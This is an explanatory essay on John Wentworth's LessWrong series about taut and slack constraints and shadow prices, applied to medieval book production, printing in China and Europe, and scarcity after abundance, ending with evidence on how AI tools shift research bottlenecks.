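# Constraints and Slackness: John Wentworth's Method for Building a Worldview from Scarce and Abundant Resources

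## Taut constraints, slack constraints and shadow prices

"Constraints & Slackness as a Worldview Generator" is an essay that John Wentworth posted in January 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Wentworth, who posts there as johnswentworth on topics ranging from alignment to epigenetics, later became known as an independent researcher on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The essay belongs to a series on what limits production. The preceding post had suggested that capital was much scarcer, relative to labour, in medieval and Renaissance China than in Europe. The essay turns the reasoning behind that guess into a general procedure, which later posts apply to manufactured goods, coordination, transport and other subjects. Three of those later posts open *Coordination & Constraint*, a collection of LessWrong posts.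 The series is based on a standard piece of optimization theory, which Wentworth explained in a companion post, "Technology Changes Constraints", with an example about medieval books.

### The optimization problem

Suppose someone chooses a plan x, meaning how much of each good to make, and wants as much as possible of some outcome f(x). Supplies of the inputs are limited:

maximize f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for each input i

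Here gᵢ(x) is the amount of input i that the plan needs and bᵢ is the amount available. Lagrange's method folds the limits into the objective by attaching a number λᵢ ≥ 0 to each of them:

L(x, λ) = f(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ (bᵢ − gᵢ(x))

This function is the Lagrangian, and the λᵢ are Lagrange multipliers. A planner who maximizes L may use more of an input than there is, but is charged λᵢ for every unit over the limit and credited λᵢ for every unit left over. With the right multipliers, the best plan under the hard limits also maximizes L when those limits are removed.

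Such multipliers do not always exist. Wentworth recommends the standard textbook, Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* (2004). In the course slides of the same name, Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel give the usual sufficient condition, which is that the problem is convex and some plan leaves a little of every input unused. A production problem is convex if a mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible and does at least as well as the average of the two. Purely linear limits do not need the requirement about unused inputs.

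At the best plan x⋆ a simple relation then holds for every input:

λᵢ (bᵢ − gᵢ(x⋆)) = 0

With the right multipliers, the best value of L equals the best attainable value of f, so the extra terms in L add up to zero. None of them can be negative, because the multipliers are at least zero and the plan stays within its limits, so each one is zero. An input that is partly unused therefore has a multiplier of zero, and its constraint is slack, while an input with a positive multiplier is fully used, and its constraint is taut. This property is called complementary slackness. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Duality in Linear Programming*, illustrate it with farmland, which is limited and commands a rent, and air, which is effectively unlimited and has no market value.

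The multiplier also has a size. Write v(b) for the best outcome that the supplies b allow. Where v has a derivative,

λᵢ = ∂v/∂bᵢ

so the multiplier is the gain in the outcome per extra unit of input i. (Boyd and colleagues have a minus sign here because they minimize a cost.) A set of lecture notes, *Convex and Linear Optimization*, proves the result for smooth problems. When bᵢ rises slightly, the best plan shifts too, but x⋆ already sits at an optimum of L, so a small shift in it makes no difference to first order. Only the direct term λᵢbᵢ remains. The notes then apply this to a firm with limited raw materials, for which λᵢ is the most it would pay for one more unit of material i. Hence the other name for the multiplier, the shadow price.

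Zvi Mowshowitz's essay "Slack", well known on the same forum, uses the word for the spare time, money and margin for error a person has when no constraints bind. Wentworth's slackness describes a single constraint, so a workshop with idle copyists and no parchment has a slack copying constraint but very little slack in Mowshowitz's sense.

### Twelve sheepskins and thirty days

In Wentworth's example, one book takes parchment from 12 sheepskins and 30 days of copying. A scriptorium has 300 sheep and 1,000 copying days. That is enough sheep for 300/12 = 25 books and enough days for 1,000/30 = 33⅓, so the scriptorium makes 25. Copying them takes 750 days and leaves 250 idle.

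The Lagrangian for B books is

L = B + λₛ(300 − 12B) + λ_d(1,000 − 30B)

and setting its derivative with respect to B to zero gives 12λₛ + 30λ_d = 1. In words, the inputs that go into one book are together worth one book. Since copying days are left over, λ_d = 0, and so λₛ = 1/12. One more sheep is worth a twelfth of a book and one more copying day is worth nothing. (Nobody sells a twelfth of a book, of course; the figure means that every dozen sheep yields one more.) The whole output of 25 books equals 300 sheep at 1/12 each. McCarl and Spreen show that this accounting is general in linear problems: shadow prices times supplies always add up to the total outcome.

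Adding sheep while holding the copying days at 1,000 changes the result. The last column of the table shows the case of a hypothetical press that cuts copying from 30 days a book to 3, an invented figure.

| Sheep | Books by hand | Left idle | One more sheep adds | One more day adds | Books with the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 250 days | 1/12 book | 0 | 25 |
| 400 | 33⅓ | nothing | 0 | 0 | 33⅓ |
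| 600 | 33⅓ | 200 sheep | 0 | 1/30 book | 50 |

In the middle row, at 400 sheep, both inputs run out together, so an extra unit of either one alone adds nothing. Losing one sheep, however, reduces output by 1/12 of a book, and losing one day reduces it by 1/30. The derivative of v does not exist there, and any pair of non-negative multipliers with 12λₛ + 30λ_d = 1 satisfies the conditions. McCarl and Spreen describe a similar case, in which the same constraint has a shadow price of 0 for an increase and 2 for a decrease, and they warn that each shadow price at such a point holds in only one direction. An input can therefore be fully used without being taut in the sense used here, which requires that a little more of it would help.

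With 300 sheep, the press is useless because it saves copying days, and the scriptorium already has more of those than it can use. Output stays at 25 books. With 600 sheep, the same press raises output from 33⅓ books to 50. Output stops there because the sheep run out again, and most of the copying days go unused.

At 300 sheep, extra copying time is useless in any amount, not just at the margin. Boyd and colleagues prove a sensitivity result which, restated for a maximization problem, says that u extra units of input i can raise the best outcome by at most λᵢu. When λᵢ is zero, no amount of that input helps if everything else stays the same. This also applies to a press that copies ten times as fast, since it is equivalent to ten times as many copying days. A large shadow price, however, doesn't guarantee a large gain. Each extra sheep adds a twelfth of a book for the first hundred extra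 sheep and nothing after that. Slackness is therefore safer to reason from, because it rules out large gains, while tautness only shows that small ones are available.

The printing press illustrates the main point of "Technology Changes Constraints". It removes the constraint on copyists' days and adds new ones on metal type, the machine, suitable ink and people who can set a page. The constraint on sheepskins remains, because printing doesn't change what the page is made of. Most technologies likewise change one step of a process and keep the requirements of all the others. The swap helps only if the old constraint is taut and the new ones are less so, and an invention that works perfectly well can fail either condition.

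### When the maker buys the inputs

Few bookmakers are limited to the skins from a fixed flock. They buy skins and hire copyists in the right proportions, so neither sits idle. The remaining limit is money, and inputs differ in their share of the total cost instead of dividing cleanly into valuable and worthless.

At invented prices of 10 per sheep and 1 per copying day, a book costs 12 × 10 + 30 × 1 = 150, of which copying is 30. A press that copied for free would cut the cost to 120, so a press can save at most 20%. If paper costing 10 a book replaces the skins, the book costs 40 and copying is still 30, so a press can save up to 75%.

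The saving per book is 30 in both cases, but one reason the share still matters is that people buy more books when books are cheaper. Suppose buyers spend 6,000 on books in total. At 150 each, they buy 40 books, and a press that makes copying free saves at most 1,200. At 40 each, they buy 150 books, and the press saves up to 4,500, before counting the extra copies that cheaper printing would sell. A press that costs 3,000 to build pays for itself only in the second case. Wentworth's earlier post *Two Kinds of Technology Change* adds a reason on the buyers' side. Buyers were already spending so much on parchment that a beautiful handwritten script raised the price relatively little, so they wanted one.

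*Transportation as a Constraint* offers a rule of thumb for when transport costs make a constraint taut. Below about 10–20% of the total cost, transport usually does not limit production, and above that people start looking for alternatives. Wentworth concedes that little data supports the rule. Applied to copying, it would put the parchment-era press, at 20%, on the edge, which seems fair. The press was worthless when supplies were fixed, but when inputs can be bought it is a modest improvement that has to recover its own cost from a small market. Tautness is then a matter of degree, and most of the economy looks more like this second case, whatever the real history of printing shows.

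### Corners and walls

*Two Kinds of Technology Change* presents the same theory as a graph whose axes are the quantities of two goods. Each constraint is a wall, and the feasible plans lie inside the walls. Prices set the direction in which profit rises fastest. The best plan lies as far in that direction as the walls allow, usually at a corner where two walls meet.

Amaldi's *Foundations of Operations Research* gives an example in which the profit from making x₁ and x₂ units of two goods is c·x₁ + x₂, and the constraints are ½x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. When c is between ½ and 2, the best plan is to make 4/3 units of each good. Raising c from 1 to 1.9 nearly doubles the value of the first good but doesn't change the best plan. At c = 2.1, the best plan is at another corner, with 2 units of the first good and none of the second.

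The walls in Wentworth's diagram represent technologies. When prices shift, the best plan moves from the corner between A and B to the corner between B and C, so producers drop A and adopt C, which they may have known about for centuries. Wentworth gives the printing press and early versions of the telegraph and the submarine as examples.

A breakthrough instead moves a wall. In Amaldi's example, with c = 1, raising the first limit from 2 to 3 lifts profit straight away from 8/3 to 10/3, so the shadow price is 2/3. In Wentworth's diagram, an improved technology A′ lets producers go past the old wall A. Anyone who was using A switches to A′ at once, without waiting for prices to change. The examples are Edison's lightbulb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

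Before a breakthrough, demand already exists, so there should be a record of people trying and failing, as with the arc lights before Edison and the gliders before the Wrights. Before a price shift, there should be an old idea that few people wanted to pay for. Wentworth draws a test for would-be inventors from this. Their technology will probably stay unused unless a recent price shift has made it profitable or they have found something that others looked for and missed.

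Readers of the post objected that price shifts usually result from another technology, so insight is still the ultimate limit. That is true, but it fits the model, because whether a change is a technological advance or a price shift depends on whose problem one is solving. Cheap paper was a technological advance for papermakers and a price shift for bookmakers. It is harder to answer the objection that Wentworth misclassifies some cases. He lists Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century computing machines among the ideas held back by a lack of demand, but one reader replied that they needed thousands of gears, cut more precisely than anyone could then manage. Wentworth answered a similar complaint about Thomas Newcomen's early steam engine by saying that, had there been earlier demand, someone would have found a design that tolerated cruder parts. He may be right, but this claim is counterfactual,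 and the same argument could be used to defend almost any example.

### Market prices as evidence

Nobody can observe a shadow price directly, so Wentworth's procedure uses market prices instead. The justification is how buyers behave. Suppose the scriptorium again has 300 sheep and 1,000 days of copying, and a book sells for 180. One more sheep adds a twelfth of a book, worth 15. If sheep cost 10, the scriptorium keeps buying them until it has 400 and the copyists have no idle time. After that, it can grow only by buying both skins and copying, which cost 150 a book, so expansion is still profitable. Rivals can make the same calculation, and as they expand, the price of a book falls towards 150, where the cost of the inputs equals the revenue. The market prices of 10 for a sheep and 1 for a day of copying are then a valid pair of shadow prices, expressed in money.

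Each step depends on buyers being free to purchase any amount at the going price, and on prices being free to move. Atkinson, in *Shadow Prices*, writes that the two sorts of price often coincide and lists what makes them differ: monopoly, monopsony (a single dominant buyer), distorting taxes, sticky prices, trade restrictions and other regulation. One of the examples is an electric utility whose regulator limits its rate of return. Capital is worth more to such a firm than its market price, and the firm over-invests in it. Under a legal ceiling on interest rates, the recorded price of capital would be misleadingly low, because people who could not borrow at the legal rate would have been willing to pay more.

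Atkinson notes that in a decentralized market, the ratio of two market prices equals the ratio of the shadow prices. The price of capital relative to labour can therefore help compare scarcity in two economies if the markets for both work reasonably well. If they don't, differences in observed prices may reflect differences in law or custom more than differences in scarcity.

### Constraints as gears

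Wentworth calls the scarcity of capital the central "gear" in the account of China and Europe. The word comes from Valentine's LessWrong post *Gears in understanding*, whose first example is a set of interlocking gears in an opaque box. Someone who knows how the gears mesh can work out which way a hidden one turns. LessWrong's page on the term lists Valentine's tests for this kind of model. One is whether a person who forgot the value of one variable could rederive it from the rest. The page also quotes Wentworth's criterion, from "Gears vs Behavior", that the model makes falsifiable predictions about the inside of a system in addition to its visible behaviour.

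The book example passes that test. A scriptorium with 300 sheep and 1,000 copying days makes 25 books a year, and so does one with 400 sheep and 750 copying days. But the first has idle copyists and would pay for more skins, while the second has a hundred surplus sheep and would pay for more copyists. Someone who claimed that parchment was the limit, and then found unused skins in the storeroom, would have been wrong about the mechanism even if they had predicted the output correctly.

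A gear in Wentworth's sense is also an intermediate cause through which many deeper causes act. Sheepskins might be scarce because of disease in the flocks, a tax on hides or a landlord who prefers wheat. Each of these leaves the scriptorium with fewer skins. An observer who knows only the number of skins can predict that copyists will be idle and that there will be little interest in printing presses, without knowing what caused the shortage.

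## The procedure, and a test of it on printing in China and Europe

The scriptorium had only two possible limits, and both were easy to count. In a whole economy, someone first has to guess which resource matters, and Wentworth's essay describes a way of guessing and checking in "4.5 steps". Its main example is the guess that China was short of capital, meaning equipment and the funds to pay for it. Such a shortage would help explain why Chinese printers made so little use of movable type, which Bi Sheng ("Pi Cheng" in Wentworth's posts) invented in the 1040s, four centuries before Gutenberg. Wentworth says the series will not test this hypothesis in depth. Economic historians have gathered much of the evidence needed for a test, though most of it dates from centuries after Bi Sheng's invention.

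### The steps

Step 1 is to pick a resource that many kinds of production use. Wentworth mentions capital, labour, transport, energy and fertile land, and less tangible things such as coordination and signals of status. The resource is just a candidate at this stage, and it can be a bad one if the category is too broad. "Capital", for example, covers a loom, a canal and a merchant's stock of unsold books, which need not all be scarce at the same time.

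Step 2, which needs no data, is to predict what people would do if the resource were taut and if it were slack. The predictions cover which machines, contracts and forms of organization people would adopt, what would happen to prices, and which other constraints would tighten or loosen. If capital is taut, people should do by hand what machines could do, and investments should earn high returns. The weakness of this step is that other causes may produce the same effects. For example, people also work by hand when the machine is badly suited to the product.

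Step 3 checks these predictions against the historical record. For capital, Wentworth suggests looking at textile machinery, water mills and the rate of return on investment, which together give a rough, qualitative idea of how taut the constraint is. Interest rates are hard to interpret, even apart from the distortions that make market prices differ from shadow prices, because a high rate may mean that funds are scarce or may compensate lenders for the risk that borrowers won't repay.

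Step 3.5 is a sanity check across industries. If scarce capital is the right explanation, China should have used labour where Europe used machines in many trades, and investment should have earned higher returns in whichever trades the Chinese invested in. The comparison is relative, so a few machines in China do not refute the explanation. But if a machine is missing from one trade and common in the others, the reason is probably specific to that trade. The check can also mislead, because barriers between trades or regions can keep prices different even when the resource matters everywhere.

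Step 4 uses the conclusion to predict things nobody has looked at yet, such as which inventions the constraint will block, which constraint will tighten next and where the trend leads. Wentworth suggests computing power as an exercise. These predictions can fail because another constraint becomes the limiting one. They are the best test of the whole procedure, since a hypothesis fitted to known facts in step 3 will agree with those facts anyway.

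### Parchment and paper

The capital hypothesis addresses a gap in an earlier explanation. In *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, which draws many of its examples from the historian Fernand Braudel, Wentworth presents the 12 sheepskins per book as historical fact and says that they cost far more than the writing. After European paper production began in earnest in the 1300s, book prices fell steeply and writing became the main expense. Printing with movable type followed about a century later. The arrival of paper can't explain the timing in China, where papermaking was already old when Bi Sheng was alive, so something else must have held movable type back there. Wentworth proposed the cost of capital.

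The European half of the story also needs better support. Parchment cost less than the figure of twelve sheep suggests, because farmers sold the wool and meat of the same animals and a parchment maker paid only for the skins. The relevant comparison is between the price of twelve prepared skins and a scribe's pay for the whole text, and Wentworth gives neither figure. Itemized accounts from people who commissioned manuscripts are the obvious place to look for them. One reader of the post also remarked that a century is a long delay if the lack of cheap paper was the only obstacle to printing.

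Comparing the cost of copying a book by hand with the cost of printing it also leaves out part of the gain from printing. According to *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), which uses data on individual products, printing changed what people published. Printers turned to shorter and simpler books for poorer and less literate readers. The cost structure also led them to offer different titles and trade them widely, when they might otherwise have competed locally with the same ones. So a press could be profitable even if it saved little on the books scribes were already making, which weakens the argument that expensive parchment made it useless. The study also supports Wentworth's general claim that a technology brings new constraints, since a printer had to find enough buyers for each title.

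### Wages and interest rates

Comparing the scarcity of capital and labour in two economies requires the prices of both in each economy. The best-known wage comparison is *Wages, prices, and living standards in China, 1738–1925*, by Allen, Bassino and colleagues. They reconstructed the daily pay of unskilled men in Beijing, Canton and Suzhou from sources that include piece rates carved on stone in Suzhou, 63 wage quotations in the records of the Dutch East India Company, and government rules for building projects. They then converted the pay into grams of silver and compared it with the wages of building labourers in Europe.

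In the mid-eighteenth century, a London labourer in full-time work earned about four times the cost of keeping a family at bare subsistence, and his daily wage in silver works out at about three times that of a labourer in Beijing. But wages in Leipzig and Milan were not appreciably higher than in the three Chinese cities at any time in that century. This is awkward for Wentworth, because European printing began in Germany and spread early to Italy. If labour cost no more there than in China, the whole difference has to come from the price of capital.

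However, the wage series starts about 700 years after Bi Sheng and nearly 300 years after Gutenberg. On the standard account, real wages in most of Europe fell over the centuries after the Black Death, so German labour may have been considerably more expensive in Gutenberg's time than in 1738.

Liu (2022), in *Wages, Labour Market, and Living Standards in China, 1530-1840*, goes back two centuries further with 6,006 wage quotations. For unskilled urban workers in the Lower Yangzi, the rich region around Suzhou, Liu's estimates are well below those of Allen and colleagues: 0.057 taels of silver (a tael is about 37 grams) a day against 0.090 in the late seventeenth century, and 0.069 against 0.086 in the late eighteenth. Liu still concludes that the gap with London in purchasing power seems to have opened only after about 1700. That result depends on using a cheaper basket of goods for the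 Chinese family and on cutting the usual London wages by a quarter, because those wages appear to be what contractors charged rather than what labourers received.

An employer choosing between workers and a machine compares the money wage with the money cost of the machine. How much rice the wage buys doesn't affect the choice. Liu's revision supports Wentworth's argument because it implies that Chinese labour was cheaper on this measure than earlier estimates suggested.

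These numbers may be unreliable. *Locating a Chronology for the Great Divergence* (O'Brien and Deng, 2015) critically surveys the published wage data for the Ming and Qing dynasties, and *Still Room for Debate on China and the Great Divergence* (Horesh, 2023) presents evidence both for and against the view that Chinese living standards were close to European ones as late as 1800. Full-time wage earners were also a minority of the Chinese workforce, so the going wage may be a poor guide to the cost of labour in a family workshop.

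The most direct evidence on capital comes from grain prices. A merchant who stores grain after the harvest gives up the interest on its value, so the price has to rise enough to cover that interest and the cost of storage. *Capital Markets in China and Britain, 1770–1860* (Keller, Shiue and Wang, 2021) infers interest rates from grain prices using a model of storage, and finds that British rates were about 3 percentage points lower than Chinese rates on average.

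So by the late eighteenth century, capital was more expensive and labour cheaper in China than in Britain, as the hypothesis requires. The evidence is strongest for Britain during the industrial revolution and weak for the German towns where printing began. Neither study has data on China in Bi Sheng's time.

### Blocks and type

By the ninth century, Chinese printers were using woodblocks, with a whole page of text carved into each block. An article in *Jaarboek voor Nederlandse Boekgeschiedenis. Jaargang 20*, a Dutch yearbook of book history, calls this far cheaper than European movable type. It took little capital and not much skill, because carvers only had to follow the outlines on the wood and did not need to be able to read. Publishers could keep the blocks, reuse them or sell them. Movable type was too expensive for widespread use in China because Chinese has so many characters.

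Readers of Wentworth's post made the same point about characters, and Angeles (2016) turned it into an economic model in *The great divergence and the economics of printing*. In the model, block printing is the rational choice for commercial producers given the Chinese script. The simulations also predict that printers would use movable type in some specific circumstances, and these closely match the historical record, which is some evidence for the model.

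Angeles also finds that block printing did not make printing in China more expensive, so it cannot be why China produced fewer books than Europe. If this is right, the lack of movable type was a slack constraint. Chinese publishers would have gained little or nothing by switching to movable type, so scarce capital is not needed to explain why they didn't.

Scarce capital could still have made matters worse, since a large script requires a large stock of type. Liu's data include 3,773 payments to woodblock engravers by Buddhist temples in the Lower Yangzi between 1601 and 1686. Until 1636 the temples paid 0.035 taels per hundred characters for carving and 0.004 for writing out the template. A carver managed about 125 characters a day, so a book of 50,000 characters took roughly 400 days to carve and cost about 19.5 taels in cash wages, probably with food on top. This was a substantial investment,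 but a publisher could make it one title at a time.

Suppose that a set of movable type has 200,000 pieces and that the same carvers cut them from wood at the same rate. The size is invented, and separate pieces would probably cost more to make than characters on a block. The set would cost 70 taels, as much as carving four books. An interest rate 3 points higher would add 2.1 taels a year to the cost of owning it, or about 48 days of a carver's cash pay. That seems too small to determine which technology a busy workshop uses. If metal type cost ten times as much, the extra interest would be 21 taels a year, slightly more than the cost of carving a book, and could well be decisive. The two explanations overlap, because a printer who needs more characters needs more capital, and the interest rate sets the cost of that capital. With an alphabet the set could be much smaller, and the interest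 rate would matter less.

Another reader argued that Gutenberg's real achievement was to cast letters cheaply from lead in a hand mould. Earlier type, made of wood, bronze or ceramic, was laborious to produce and wore out quickly. On this view the press was a breakthrough like Edison's lightbulb, and cheap paper alone did not make it viable. Korea is a partial test of this view. Hippe (2015) points out that Koreans printed with movable metal type centuries before Gutenberg and also had an alphabet, yet no economic breakthrough followed, so metal type was evidently not enough. The alphabet is weaker evidence than it seems, because it dates only from the 1440s and Korean printers kept using Chinese characters for most serious books. The Korean case also doesn't show that metal type was cheap to make.

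Japan is stronger evidence against the capital hypothesis. Printers there adopted movable type and gave it up less than fifty years later, and a shortage of capital doesn't easily explain why they would stop using equipment they already owned. In *Printing Technologies and Book Production in Seventeenth Century Japan*, Kornicki (2025) argues that they returned to carved blocks because blocks made it much easier to provide the glosses that Japanese readers relied on. The argument focuses on two popular medical texts that were printed first with type and then from blocks, which is limited evidence for a conclusion about a whole industry.

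### Do other industries agree?

Printing now looks like the kind of case that step 3.5 is meant to catch. Printers had good reasons, related to scripts and readers, to choose woodblocks, and those reasons don't apply to grinding grain or spinning thread. The hypothesis could still be right about much of the rest of the economy even if it is wrong about printing.

Wentworth suggests a wider pattern in the discussion under *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, where he lists other things that China adopted less than Europe because capital was expensive: windmills, water mills, artillery, the slave trade and eventually automation. This is the right sort of evidence, but he gives no figures, and the items differ in more than their need for capital. The use of artillery also depends on who is fighting whom, and the slave trade depended on much besides the price of ships.

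The wage and interest data help show whether labour and capital each had a single price. Liu finds no significant difference in pay between urban industries such as construction and handicrafts, which suggests that labour was about equally scarce in all of them. But urban work paid about 1.5 times as much as farm work, so an urban workshop had more reason to save labour than a farm did. A single figure for "the price of labour in China" hides this difference. For capital, Keller and colleagues find that markets in the Yangzi Delta less than 200 kilometres apart were almost as well integrated as British ones. At greater distances, interest rates in Britain were twice as closely correlated.

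That unevenness would allow a sharper test of the kind described in step 4. If expensive capital kept machines out, Chinese districts with cheap credit should have used more machinery than districts with similar wages and expensive credit. Comparing districts within China would also hold constant the script and much of the law and culture that differed between China and Europe.

Innovation may explain the broad record better than abundant capital does. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (2025) attributes the growing gap in income per head between north-western Europe and the Yangzi Delta to different paths of innovation. It relies on total factor productivity, a measure of how much output an economy gets from its labour, capital and other inputs, which grew strongly in Britain after the Black Death. If Europe pulled ahead mainly by getting more out of its inputs, then having more capital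 mattered less than Wentworth supposes. The effects of innovation and capital are hard to separate, though, because new techniques often come in the form of new machines, which someone has to finance.

### Why was capital scarce?

One reader asked whether, on Wentworth's account, anyone who introduced banking to China would have made a fortune. Wentworth replied that scarce capital is only the first part of the model, and that the answer depends on what made it scarce. Perhaps population growth absorbed every surplus, leaving little to invest. Weak property rights and unenforceable contracts may have made investing unsafe. Or there may have been plenty of savers and good projects, but no way to bring them together. Banking solves only the last of these problems. It also requires other things, including enforceable contracts and people with money to spare, and it spreads only if these requirements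 are less of a constraint than the shortage it relieves. Wentworth thought that China almost certainly had the necessary banking techniques and used them less than Europe did, but admitted not having studied why.

The figures from Keller and colleagues provide a little evidence on this. Nearby markets in the Yangzi Delta were almost as well integrated as those in Britain, so some savers and borrowers must have been finding each other. It therefore seems unlikely that the Delta completely lacked surplus or workable contracts by the late eighteenth century. The weaker links between distant markets fit the third explanation best, but they could equally reflect contracts that were hard to enforce far from home.

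Other readers suggested underlying causes. One noted that Gutenberg ran a business with 25 employees on borrowed money in a free city, where the aristocracy had little power, and that China had no free cities. Another thought that merchants' low social standing discouraged people from going into finance. Both suggestions are compatible with Wentworth's model, because they would act through the supply of capital. An intermediate cause has the advantage of fitting with different underlying causes, but this also makes the hypothesis hard to refute by arguing about institutions, so a refutation would need evidence about capital itself.

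A reader raised a more fundamental objection, that constraints explain the difference between two societies only if both have the same goals. Medieval Europeans presumably welcomed prosperity, but the rulers of Sparta, as Karl Popper described them, valued stability above all. By the reader's account, a Chinese government once burned its large ships because it feared the effects of foreign trade. The objection is correct in theory, because the same supplies have different shadow prices for people with different aims, and extra capital may be worth nothing to a ruler who wants no change. It matters more for ocean-going ships, which a government could forbid, than for printing, where Angeles can explain the choice of technology by assuming that commercial publishers acted in their own interest.

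### Growth diagnostics

Development economists have a similar procedure for deciding what a poor country should fix first. "Growth Diagnostics" (2005), by Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco, starts from low private investment and works down a tree of possible causes. Either finance is too expensive or investment pays too little. If it pays too little, the reason may be poor infrastructure or a lack of skills, or investors may be unable to keep what they earn because of taxes, corruption or weak property rights. As in Wentworth's step 3, prices help to choose between the branches. Brazil had high interest rates and investors eager for funds, so the paper judged finance to be the binding constraint there. In El Salvador, interest rates were low but few people wanted to invest. Critics found it hard to defend choosing a single constraint. Several may bind at once, as the sheep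 and copying days do when they run out together, and then relieving one achieves little. The countries that most need a diagnosis often have the worst price data, and two analysts who begin with different lists of causes can reach different conclusions about the same economy.

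## What becomes scarce when something else becomes abundant

Relieving one shortage usually exposes another. When the scriptorium's flock grows from 300 sheep to 600, output rises by a third, and all of the value moves from the sheep to the copying days. The copyists, rather than the owner of the flock, now have something scarce to sell.

Wentworth's procedure uses this shift in scarcity to predict change. When a resource becomes abundant, the inputs that people combine with it should become more expensive, and inventions that save those inputs should become profitable. The mathematics implies only that, as long as people want more output, something will stop it from rising. To predict the next constraint, a forecaster needs to know roughly how much of every other input is unused. A forecaster who names the constraint only after seeing what becomes expensive can always claim success.

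### A machine that copies anything

"Material Goods as an Abundant Resource" takes the idea to an extreme, using a short story from a 1958 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Two machines appear in front of a city hall, each with two pans and a button. Anyone who puts an object in one pan and presses the button gets an exact copy in the other. The machines can also copy each other, so within hours hardly anything material is scarce. One reader noticed that a copied loaf is exactly as stale as the original, so the town still needs a baker. Business continues, and a grocer plans to replace the supermarket with a delicatessen that stocks one each of thousands of fancy foods, because people who can copy anything will still pay for variety.

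Wentworth argues that the real economy is heading the same way. Music and video files already cost almost nothing to copy, and for many manufactured goods the main cost has shifted from materials to design and engineering. In the post's example, the machine can copy a college degree certificate but not its value, because the certificate is a badge of achievement and is worth nothing if everybody has one. Wentworth therefore predicts that as goods become cheaper, competition for status will take up more of the economy. This can leave everyone with less money and the same rank as before. One way out is to have more subcultures, each with its own ranking, so that a barista can have high status among hipsters without having any among economists.

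One reader objected that they had wanted a degree for a different reason, which was to get a good job and earn the money for a good life. If goods had been free, they would have studied botany instead. Wentworth claims that "there will always be a taut constraint somewhere", but in the optimization problem this is false for anyone who can get enough. If f reaches its highest possible value at a plan that leaves some of every input unused, every constraint is slack and every multiplier is zero. The reader describes someone close to that point, at least for things money can buy. Time would still be scarce, because a duplicator can't add hours to the day, but that scarcity doesn't force anyone to compete for status.

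The two views imply different futures for universities. In a world of free goods, demand for degrees should collapse if students mainly want income, but hold up or grow if they mainly want status. Wentworth has no data on this. The reader pointed to retired people and to those who save hard so that they can stop working early, which shows that some people do stop competing once they have enough. The post comes closest to a measurement when it discusses a related prediction, that businesses will lobby for artificial scarcity as real scarcity disappears. Wentworth reports that spending on lobbying was far higher than fifty years earlier but had levelled off over the previous decade. This levelling off fits the prediction badly, unless goods stopped getting cheaper at the same time.

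Two further posts apply the same reasoning to less tangible resources. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth argues that cheap travel and communication have made coordination taut. A small firm making doilies can now sell to the whole world, but it still has to find the people who want doilies. The price evidence is the high pay of managers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers, whose work is getting other people to work together. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* covers interfaces, which translate what a person wants into a form that a system can act on. The designer Don Norman once owned a fridge with separate dials for the freezer and the fresh food but only one thermostat, so each dial changed both temperatures. Translating what people want into a form that the law or a computer can act on is much harder, so lawyers and programmers are well paid. Wentworth sees AI alignment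 as an interface problem too. High pay is ambiguous evidence of scarcity, though. A reviewer of the coordination post suggested that coordination jobs may also pay well because they are risky, or because they depend on credentials, contacts and legal privileges that few people have.

### Bullet holes and databases

"Theory and Data as Constraints" begins with a legend about the statistician Abraham Wald. During the Second World War, the American military recorded where returning planes had bullet holes, and commanders wanted to add armour where the holes were most common. Wald advised them to armour the places with the fewest holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Wentworth points out that to get the data, people had to examine hundreds of aircraft after each mission, add up the results by hand and send them to New York, while the theory probably took Wald a day at most. He concludes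 that data was the taut constraint and that theory was abundant.

Judged by shadow prices, the legend suggests the opposite. The commanders already had the data, and another thousand bullet holes would only have made them more confident in the wrong answer, while one day of Wald's time reversed the decision. An input's cost is a good guide to its marginal value only if buyers know what it is worth to them, and the commanders didn't know they needed a statistician. As Wentworth recognizes later in the post, people who lack theory often can't tell, and they can't reliably buy good theory if they don't already know how to recognize it. A low price for theory is therefore weak evidence that theory is abundant.

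Wentworth then argues that the internet made data abundant and left theory as the limiting factor. Biologists have enormous databases of genes and proteins, but their ability to turn these into cures remains disappointing. Economists have records of prices and trade that they don't know how to use. Data science is a good example of an industry forming around a newly taut constraint. It became a profession about a decade after the internet took off, because companies had piles of data they didn't know how to use.

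Wentworth illustrates what theory adds with an app whose daily sign-ups looked random. If users decide independently, the daily count should vary by roughly its square root, or about 10 either way on an average of 100. The real variation was far larger, so something had to be affecting many users at once. The cause was that the servers sometimes ran out of capacity. Knowing how much variation to expect made it possible to discover this without more data.

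In the post's boldest claim, Wentworth bets that all the data needed in principle to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease is already online. One reader thought this was a weak claim if it allows for a superintelligence with unlimited computing power, which might need far less data. Another pointed out that data can be free to download but still take a lot of work to read and organize.

### Experiments as the next bottleneck

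AI provides a test of Wentworth's view that science already had the data it needed, because it makes analysis abundant and supplies a good deal of theory as well. If he was right, the added analysis should turn existing data into discoveries; otherwise, scientists should run short of experiments.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists about how AI had changed their work. On average, they reported saving nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI, and they were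 reporting their own productivity. A growing backlog is also a mixed sign, since ideas may go untested because they aren't very good.

A randomized trial gives firmer evidence, though only for social science. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 researchers who had not adopted coding agents received access to one, Claude Code, for two months. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. A constraint late in the research process would produce this result, but so would delay, because six months is not long to finish a social science paper.

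The next constraint also differs between fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes this argument about validation, attributing rapid progress in theoretical computer science partly to formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check a proof automatically. Nobody can check a predicted protein function that way. Hall explains that someone has to make the protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and handle only a limited range of experiments.

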